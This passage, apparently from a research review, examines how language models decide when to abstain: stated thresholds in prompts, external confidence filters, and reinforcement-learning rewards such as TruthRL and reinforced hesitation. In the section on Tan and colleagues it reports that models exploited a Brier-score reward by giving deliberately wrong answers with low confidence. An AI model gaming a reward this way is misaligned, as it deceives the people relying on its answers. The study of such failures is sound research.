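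The checkpoints did better when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Their average rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints, which had scored at most 0.05 with a real question, reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models did better on a bare gamble than on a science question with the same payoffs. According to Moon's summary of that work, models also chose better when they worked out the answer, their confidence and the expected payoff in separate steps.

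One reason may be that a model does not fully accept the stated probability when it can see its own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment about as much weight as the stated probability. But this cannot explain OLMo 3's results, because its decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability and still hardly changed with the threshold.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more to the threshold when Moon supplied a probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions normally with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. They could compare two numbers they were given, but this did not lead them to apply the threshold to their own confidence.

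### Whether confidence causes abstention

The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that confidence affects abstention. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, and steering its internal activity toward low or high confidence changed this rate substantially in both directions. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and about 26% from a change in how the model used confidence to decide.

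The design of the intervention weakens this conclusion somewhat. They built it by comparing 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with 25 on which that preference was weak. The resulting pattern of activity may therefore represent willingness to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. If so, shifting the model's activity along it would change abstention almost by definition.

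The extra abstention was also not very selective, which shows that a model's confidence can control whether it answers without being a good guide to whether it is right. When pushed hardest toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed hardest toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. The additional answers were right about half the time, only a little less often than the answers it gave when most cautious.

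Kumaran and colleagues then gave the model a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Their prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence influenced its decisions about as much as the threshold did.

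However, GPT-4o was too cautious. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its decisions, GPT-4o at 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 46%. Under the rule, that threshold should be 80%. The fitted formula implies that even at 100% confidence it would be only about 82%. GPT-4o also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose, instead of switching at a clear cut-off.

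GPT-4o may have been this cautious partly because the prompt offered expert advice. Under the earlier formula for passing a question to a person, free and perfectly accurate advice is worth as much as a right answer, so a model should take it whenever it has any doubt. The prompt included an instruction to follow the stated threshold, but the offer of such advice would justify abstaining more often than that threshold requires.

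When Gemma received the same prompt as GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. The results therefore show that these models can base abstention on confidence under a suitable prompt, but are weaker evidence of how they behave under an arbitrary one.

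### Rewarding abstention or penalizing errors

A prompt can raise the confidence threshold for answering by rewarding abstention or by increasing the penalty for an error. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that state this reward and penalty, ask for the model's confidence, and add principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In their main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.7.

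The experiment tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B on PopQA. Whenever a model abstained, it then had to guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.6% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 80.8% of those it would have got right.

GPT-5 mini still had an average payoff of about 0.34, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining, because it answered 56.4% of the questions and got only 64.5% of those right, below the 70% threshold. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut its coverage to 29.0% but raised its selective accuracy to 78.0%, for an average payoff of about 0.45. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2% of the questions, so the instruction is not a reliable substitute.

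Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a cut-off on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. The prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better on average across the three models, although the cut-off did slightly better for GPT-5 mini.

They conclude that the reward for abstaining influenced selective answering more than any other part of the prompt. Moon adds, from the same work, that models responded far more to this reward than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference is rational, because starting from their main payoffs, raising the reward by 0.1 raises the threshold by 5 percentage points, while raising the penalty by 0.1 raises it by only about 1.4. But a reward of 0.4 with a penalty of 1 gives the same threshold as no reward with a penalty of 2.33, so a model that follows the rule should make the same decisions in both cases.

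This finding seems to conflict with Moon's, since Kalai and colleagues' wording also rewards abstention and Moon found that increasing the reward hardly changed behaviour. Moon suggests that both findings can be true if models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstention at all, but not much to the size of the reward.

### Why the results differ

None of these experiments found a model that applied a stated threshold exactly, but their results differ on how much abstention responds to it. Models abstained more as the threshold or penalty rose in the studies by Kalai and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. Abstention barely changed across penalties in the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested with RiskEval and in Moon's small models.

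Differences between the models are the most likely explanation for the contrast between Moon's results and those of Kalai and colleagues. The choice of questions probably does not explain it, because Moon also tested the four final models on 200 questions from *SimpleQA Verified*, using Kalai and colleagues' wording and grading instructions. None of the models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

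Model size may be one of those differences. In the three families where Moon tested two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied a probability. But with the "I abstain" line, none of the larger models changed its abstention by more than 3.4 points. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the trend could still matter in leading models.

Kalai and colleagues' four models also reason before they answer, so they can estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. Moon also tested two small reasoning models. When the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.9, abstention rose from 35% to 38% of 100 questions for OLMo 3 Think and fell from 20% to 16% of 200 questions for RL-Zero General. With only 100 questions, the OLMo 3 Think result is consistent with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 12.

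Gemma's response to paraphrases showed that wording matters. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt described the comparison step by step, and their models had to reply with a single number from a short list, so abstaining was always an obvious option. In free-form answers, a model has to produce an abstention on its own.

The grader can change the results too. Moon's main grader was a language model, which agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies. A simple program that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence agreed on only 84%. When the program graded the replies, the final OLMo 3 failed the question-by-question test on 53.7% of questions instead of 40.1%. The rate for the other three models fell to 2.3% or less because the program missed nearly all their abstentions.

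The grader also affected whether decisions appeared to follow stated confidence. With the main grader, the checkpoints were about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This small difference disappeared when the program did the grading.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model does not follow a stated threshold, a developer can apply the threshold to the model's confidence instead. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question and recorded, as a confidence score, the probability it gave to its answer being true. To convert this score into an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, Moon used graded examples to measure how often answers with a given score were right. Moon released an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold.

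The developer's program makes the comparison, so coverage falls as the threshold rises, as the rule requires. The table compares results for this external threshold and the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, external | Selective accuracy, line | Selective accuracy, external | Score, line | Score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
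| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it released many more answers. When Moon compared the two methods on equal numbers of answers, they did not clearly differ in which questions they selected. At 0.75, the difference in score was within the margin of error.

The conversion from score to probability depends on the questions it was fitted on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the external threshold released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored about −0.26, while the "I abstain" line scored slightly above zero. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it made the system too cautious. The system still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, scoring about 0.28 against 0.08, but did not clearly beat it at 0.75.

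Fumera and colleagues found this defect in using a single threshold. The same score can correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of case. A developer therefore needs graded examples that resemble the questions users will ask. For the final OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, 200 graded examples were enough to beat always abstaining, but 100 were not.

### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to teach the final OLMo 3 to follow the threshold in the prompt. For each of 2,276 TriviaQA training questions, the target was to answer if the model's converted confidence exceeded the stated threshold and to reply "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained one version on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test questions each version answered, next to the external threshold it was supposed to imitate.

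| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64 | 27 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| External threshold | 68 | 36 | 27 | 10 | 1 |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should never reduce coverage. It had not trained on 0.3, and at 0.9 nearly all its training targets were abstentions, so it had few examples of how decisions should change with the threshold. The second version answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it failed the question-by-question test on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first.

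But the second version did not apply new thresholds precisely. Moon had decided in advance to check whether its decisions at an untrained threshold matched the external rule for that threshold better than the rule for the neighbouring trained thresholds. They did not at any of the four untrained thresholds tested. At a threshold of 0.75, this version also scored no better than always abstaining. Moon trained it only once and on 50% more examples, so the additional thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

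Both versions' learned behavior also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's coverage from 1% to about 94%, and the second version's from about 5% to 93%. When Moon stated the penalty in points instead of giving a threshold, both versions answered roughly 30% to 45% of questions, and they did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

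Another approach was to train the model to state its confidence accurately and then apply an external threshold. For OLMo 3, two of three training runs produced a model that stated 29% confidence for almost every answer, so the number could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Both methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in its training data, the version trained to answer or abstain scored 0.09, compared with −0.05 before training. Stated confidence with an external threshold scored 0.07. Each Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but the results suggest that the failures on OLMo 3 do not reflect a general limit of training.

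## Experiments that train on the penalty

A developer can build the penalty into a model's training instead of stating it in a prompt. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the standard reward is binary grading, which gives 1 for a right reply and 0 for anything else.

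*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, wherever the model is later used. A company that used this reward to train one model for a trivia game and another for advice on drug doses would teach both to answer when they are more likely right than wrong.

### How a group of replies changes the model

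TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model samples several replies to the same question. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model samples eight replies, with two right, four wrong and two abstentions. The rewards add up to −2, so the average is −0.25 and an abstention is better than average. If four replies are right and two are wrong instead, the average is +0.25 and an abstention is worse than average.

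| Right, wrong, abstained | Average reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2 | −0.25 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 0 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.25 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 3, 5, 0 | −0.25 | +1.29 | −0.77 | none sampled |
| 0, 0, 8 | 0 | none sampled | none sampled | 0 |

With a penalty of c, the average is below 0 when fewer than c/(1 + c) of the attempts are right. The update therefore applies the reject-option rule to the model's success rate on that question, without asking the model for a probability. A group with an abstention and at least one right answer can make abstaining more likely, although Wei and colleagues describe all such groups as discouraging it. For example, with a penalty of 1, a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions has an average of −0.375, so it encourages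 abstention.

The same update also makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. After training, a model may score higher because it answers better, is better at choosing when to answer, or answers less often. Comparing selective accuracy at equal coverage rules out the last explanation.

### Why a model can settle on one action

Under binary grading, an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer. If the group contains a right answer, the abstention's reward is below the group's average, so training makes abstention less likely. If the group contains no right answer, all rewards are equal and training doesn't change how likely abstention is. Training can therefore only lower the abstention rate, which soon fell almost to zero in Wei and colleagues' run with binary grading.

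A three-valued reward can have the same result if the model rarely abstains before training. A model that abstains 2% of the time produces an abstention in only about 15% of groups of eight replies, and one that abstains 0.1% of the time in fewer than 1%. In the remaining groups, there is no abstention to reinforce, and the size of the penalty has no effect. Terven and colleagues point out the latter for their own scale, which gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If every reply is an answer, raising t lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the average cancels the change.

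The opposite collapse happens when all eight replies are abstentions, because their rewards are equal and there is no update. A high penalty makes this more likely early in training, when the model still gets most questions wrong and abstaining is the better choice. As the model answers less often, it also produces fewer of the correct answers whose rewards could reflect an improvement in its skill.

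Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem when the penalty is not 1. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective threshold in such groups is therefore 0.5, even when the penalty is 9. Terven and colleagues left this division out.

### Training at a penalty of 1

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They compared TruthRL to binary-reward training and to R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 replies to each training question, changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the targets. Coverage and selective accuracy in the table follow from their percentages of right and wrong answers.

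| CRAG test | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with documents, before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 92.3% | 53% |
| Llama with documents, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Llama with documents, TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 76.0% | 74% |
| Qwen without documents, before training | 30.6 | 48.1 | 78.7% | 39% |
| Qwen without documents, R-Tuning | 14.5 | 21.9 | 36.4% | 40% |
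| Qwen without documents, TruthRL | 24.9 | 8.7 | 33.6% | 74% |

In the Qwen rows, R-Tuning and TruthRL have nearly equal coverage. R-Tuning cut coverage by more than half but left selective accuracy almost unchanged, so the model just answered fewer questions. With TruthRL, 74% of the model's answers were right. It gave fewer right answers in total than the untrained model, so most of the gain came from choosing which questions to answer.

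With retrieved documents, Llama gave more right answers after TruthRL than before, although it answered fewer questions. Some of that gain must come from better answering, since the binary reward raised the number of right answers even further. Per hundred questions, TruthRL led to 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones than the binary reward, which is worthwhile at any penalty above about 0.2.

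*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this reward according to how often the model succeeds. It adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group. In the group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, s is one-third, so the abstentions' advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The added term is positive when s is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so TIAR strengthens the push toward or away from abstaining but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

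The first attempt added the extra amount to the reward. On hard questions, this raised the group's average reward and so reduced the advantage of the rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adding the amount after calculating the advantages avoids this problem.

The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. Pan and colleagues trained both on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes many questions with false premises or missing information. For Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had the higher abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets and the higher accuracy on 11 of 24. The abstention score combines how many unanswerable questions a model abstains on with how many of its abstentions are justified. Each method had only one training run. Shrinking the added term to 0.3 of its size made both measures much worse, while 0.5 worked about as well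 as the full amount. This uneven pattern could reflect chance differences between runs. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but their detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, show TIAR best or tied for best in only two for Llama and three for Qwen3-8B.

### Training at other penalties

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. They concluded that 0 works best, but they judged all three versions at a penalty of 1, which favours the version trained for that penalty. Re-scoring their results for Llama with documents changes the comparison.

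| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at c = 1/3 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

At a penalty of 3, only the version trained at 0.75 beats always abstaining. It answered 9.7 fewer questions per hundred than the version trained at 0.5, with 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones. This is equivalent to dropping answers that are right 63% of the time, which a model should give at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold at 0.75. The additional answers from the version trained at 0.25 were right only about 13% of the time, too seldom to justify answering even at its own threshold.

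In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a wider range of penalties with a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, each with one penalty from 0 to 20, on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie.

The copy trained at a penalty of 0 answered every puzzle and got about 84% right. The copy trained at a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong. Dropping 19.5% of the first copy's answers at random would have left about 13% of all puzzles wrong. Training therefore taught the model to pick out the puzzles it would probably get wrong.

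Many of those abstentions came after one line of reasoning had failed on a puzzle that the model could solve by trying again. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the same model again after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts in all, abstentions fell to 0.5% and right answers rose to 92.5%. Roughly four-fifths of the added answers were right, well above the threshold of 0.5.

At a penalty of 10, the model came close to the collapse described above. Its abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around the 80th training step, then fell to 10% by the 300th. At a penalty of 20, the model did collapse and ended up abstaining on everything, although a better policy was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the copy trained at 10 with a penalty of 20 per error, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, against 0 for always abstaining. The reward rules may have contributed to the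 collapse, because they deducted half the error penalty, in this case 10 points, for a badly formatted reply.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores below are calculated from their percentages.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
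| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each copy does best at the penalty it was trained on. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five errors for each right answer lost, so the added abstentions mostly replaced errors. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each error avoided, which is a poor trade for most uses but a good one when an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

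A developer would rather train one model that adjusts to a stated penalty than store a separate copy for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained only on a penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on varying penalties. They suggest that training treats part of the variation in the penalty as noise and settles near one average policy.

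Wu, Liu and colleagues take a similar approach in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the user states a threshold t, and a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 2t − 1. The general formula for the threshold then gives (2t − 1 + 1)/2 = t, so the reward favors answering when the model's chance of being right is above t, whatever t the user states. The experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues shows that a model trained with a correct incentive may still learn little about the number in its prompt.

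### Learned policies and confidence filters

A trained policy should also beat the simpler alternative of leaving the model unchanged and applying an external threshold to its confidence. Terven and colleagues compared the two in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from TriviaQA. They trained four versions by reinforcement learning, with three runs each. One version's reward followed the threshold stated in the prompt, while another was trained on the same prompts but always with a penalty of 3.

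For the filter, the original model judged whether its own answer was true, and the researchers used 500 graded examples to convert the resulting score into a probability. They also trained a separate copy of the model, the selector, on 8,000 graded answers, only to predict whether an answer was right. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. At a threshold of t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0.

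| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Errors among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained, penalty always 3 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Filter on the original model | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
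| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning improved the score greatly over the prompt alone, but mainly by moving it close to 0, the score for always abstaining. At equal coverage, the trained versions got a larger share of their answers wrong than the filter did. On a shared set of 200 questions with a stated threshold of 0.6, the version trained with the fixed penalty and the filter each answered about 46%, but the trained version got 32.4% of its answers wrong and the filter 22.6%. The version whose reward followed the threshold answered 24.5% of these questions at a stated threshold of 0.95 and got 24.5% of its answers wrong. The filter answered 23.5% at a threshold of 0.75 and got 17.0% of its answers wrong.

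The selector did improve the choice of answers. On the full test, at a threshold of 0.65, the selector and the filter each released about 40% of the same set of candidate answers, but 16.2% of the answers the selector released were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Fitting a new conversion from the original confidence score to a probability on all 8,000 graded answers gave no such gain, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that the original score did not contain.

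The trained policies hardly responded to the unseen thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the version whose reward followed the threshold and by 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty. The selector's coverage fell much more, from about 41% to 21%, because a program outside the model made the comparison with the threshold. The version of OLMo 3 that Moon trained on four thresholds also responded much more to unseen ones, but it learned from targets computed with an external threshold.

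These results do not show that reinforcement learning is generally worse than a filter. Terven and colleagues trained each policy on only 504 questions, and the effects of their reward changes were positive in some runs and negative in others. They also graded by exact match, so a correct answer worded differently from the expected one counted as an error during training. Wei and colleagues graded with a language model, used different data and settings, and got much larger gains.

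### Transfer to new questions

TruthRL's training on CRAG partly carried over to three other sets of factual questions. For Qwen without documents, selective accuracy rose from 32% to 48% on NaturalQuestions, from 29% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 9% to 40% on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. A model that follows a threshold of 0.5 should get more than half of its answers right, but Qwen did so only on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, both models trained with TruthRL scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, with or without documents.

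R-Tuning handled a change of subject much worse than TruthRL did. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while the untrained model got 83.0% right. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning had taught the model to say "I don't know" habitually, whereas the TruthRL model still distinguished problems it could solve from factual questions it could not answer.

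In the Terven study, every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the selector's answers were right. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall. After a reviewer checked a sample of replies and the researchers corrected the labels, the selector's average score at the two thresholds rose from −0.012 to −0.004, still no better than abstaining. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the original confidence score did, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions, as Moon's were on PopQA.

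Mohamadi and colleagues report that their ordered trade-off between errors and abstentions also held when they trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another. Both sets cover medicine, so this is an easier test than moving from facts to mathematics.

### Training the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer and a confidence, rather than to decide whether to answer. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, which favours the most likely answer and a calibrated probability that it is correct. A developer can then apply any threshold to the stated confidence without retraining the model.

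In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues tested whether models exploit rewards that lack this property (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*). They trained three small models with different rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA. For a harder version of HotpotQA, they removed two source documents at random from each question. The table shows the percentage of these harder questions that Qwen2.5 3B got right.

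| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the Brier score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers and report low confidence in them. Doubling the weight of the Brier score is equivalent to halving the reward for a right answer, so a deliberate error earns more reward whenever the model's best answer is more likely wrong than right. Compared with training on correctness alone, the model lost more than half of its right answers on the hard questions, where such cases are most common, but only about a sixth on the easy ones. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so the deliberate errors are another form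 of the collapse to abstaining.

Models do not always learn to exploit the loophole. The doubled Brier score did not reduce accuracy on BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero on the harder DeepMath. Training on correctness minus the Brier score kept accuracy within about two percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone on all of these sets. On BigMath it also left the model well calibrated, while the model trained on correctness alone was overconfident.

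Tan and colleagues also tried rewards that treat overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. They derived a general family of safe rewards from the framework of Kalai and colleagues by taking the payoff from answering or abstaining and averaging it across thresholds, as Wu, Liu and colleagues had done. Lighter penalties for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. The choice of weights therefore affects which errors remain after training, even when honest confidence is the best policy under every reward in the family.

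Mohamadi and colleagues used MATH to compare their model copies, each trained for a single penalty, with a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method. They applied an external threshold to the latter model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer. The two methods scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but the separate copies scored higher at every other penalty, especially the highest ones. A single confidence score is more flexible, but on these problems it was somewhat less accurate for deciding when to answer.

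## Why one threshold fails for open-ended answers

The experiments so far asked for a name, a number or a choice among options, so a grader could mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. People also ask language models for biographies, explanations and proofs. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that a sentence about Amelia Earhart can contain separate claims about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth. A model may give the first two a high probability and the exact day a lower one. The threshold c/(1 + c) doesn't apply to this sentence, because the sentence has no single probability of being right and no fixed payoff for each outcome.

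The worked examples below use invented numbers for illustration, except where the figures come from a named study.

### Many claims in one reply

Suppose a model can write a biography of twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. With a penalty of 3 for an error, the threshold is 0.75, so the model should abstain, even though on average nineteen of the twenty claims would be true. For the whole biography to reach the threshold, each claim would need about a 98.6% chance of being true.

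The model could write less. The probability that every claim is true is 0.77 with five claims and 0.74 with six, so five is the most it can include and still do better than abstaining.

| Claims in the reply | Probability that all are true | All-or-nothing score at c = 3 | Score at c = 3, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
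| 6 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.36 | −1.57 | 16.0 |

Even five claims are too many to maximize the all-or-nothing score. A fully true biography earns 1 point whatever its length, so the best one makes a single claim. If the reward and the penalty both grew in proportion to the number of claims, the best length would still be only three claims.

The threshold rule assumes that a reply is either right or wrong, which fails for open-ended answers. The assumption holds again if each claim is scored separately. When a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a claim with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, so the model should keep all twenty claims and expect 16 points. The model can then use the original threshold to choose which claims to include.

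Scoring an answer claim by claim rewards padding. "Earhart was a human being" earns the same point as her date of birth and is less likely to be wrong. Each added truism raises the total, so a model maximising the score should never stop writing. Dividing the total by the number of claims doesn't fix this. If a model adds ten truisms to ten claims that are each 80% likely to be true, the expected share of true claims rises from 80% to 90%, though the reader learns nothing more.

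An evaluator can discourage padding by giving claims different values. If a claim earns v points when true and loses c points when false, the model should include it when its probability of being true, p, exceeds c/(v + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75 for a claim worth 1 point and 0.97 for a claim worth 0.1. A truism worth 0.01 would still pass if the model were certain of it, so the evaluator also needs to deduct a little for the reader's time. If each claim loses 0.02 points this way, the truism scores −0.01 and the model should leave it out.

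Someone has to supply these values. Goren and colleagues count each distinct claim once and measure how far it narrows the set of people it could describe, so repetitions add nothing and truisms add almost nothing. This measures information, not usefulness. Earhart's shoe size might narrow the set as much as her profession does, but few readers would want to know it.

### When claims depend on one another

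The figure of 0.36 depends on the errors being independent, but the figure of 16 does not. Suppose all twenty claims come from one article, which has a 5% chance of being about a different person with the same name, so that the claims are either all true or all false. The expected score, counted claim by claim, is still 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 60 = 16, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts are not independent.

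Under all-or-nothing grading, the model should write the biography based on a single article, which is entirely true with probability 0.95, and abstain from the one with independent errors, which is entirely true with probability 0.36. Confidence in each claim is 95% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. It could also be 95% if every such biography contained exactly one error in an unpredictable place, and the probability that a biography is entirely true would then be zero.

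The same contrast appears in multi-label classification, where a system attaches several labels to one item, such as all the topics of a news article. Researchers often measure errors by Hamming loss, the share of labels the system gets wrong. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that the best prediction under this loss comes from applying a threshold to each label's own probability, whether or not the labels are independent. Under the alternative, subset 0/1 loss, a mistake on a single label is already "a complete failure", as *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) puts it. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) describes capturing the dependence between labels as crucial for subset 0/1 loss and, in theory, unnecessary for Hamming loss.

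Two sets of biographies can have the same average score but different risks of a very low one. One in twenty of the biographies based on a single article scores −60. When errors are independent, a biography scores below zero only if at least six claims are false, which happens about once in 3,000 biographies. Adding up claims in this way does not suit a reader who would be ruined by one thoroughly false biography, because the harm to that reader grows faster than the number of errors.

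All-or-nothing grading is appropriate for a mathematical proof. If a proof has twenty steps, each independently 95% likely to be correct, the whole proof is sound with probability 0.36. The model cannot improve the proof by leaving out a step it doubts, because that would create a gap, whereas a biography with one of its twenty claims removed still has nineteen useful ones.

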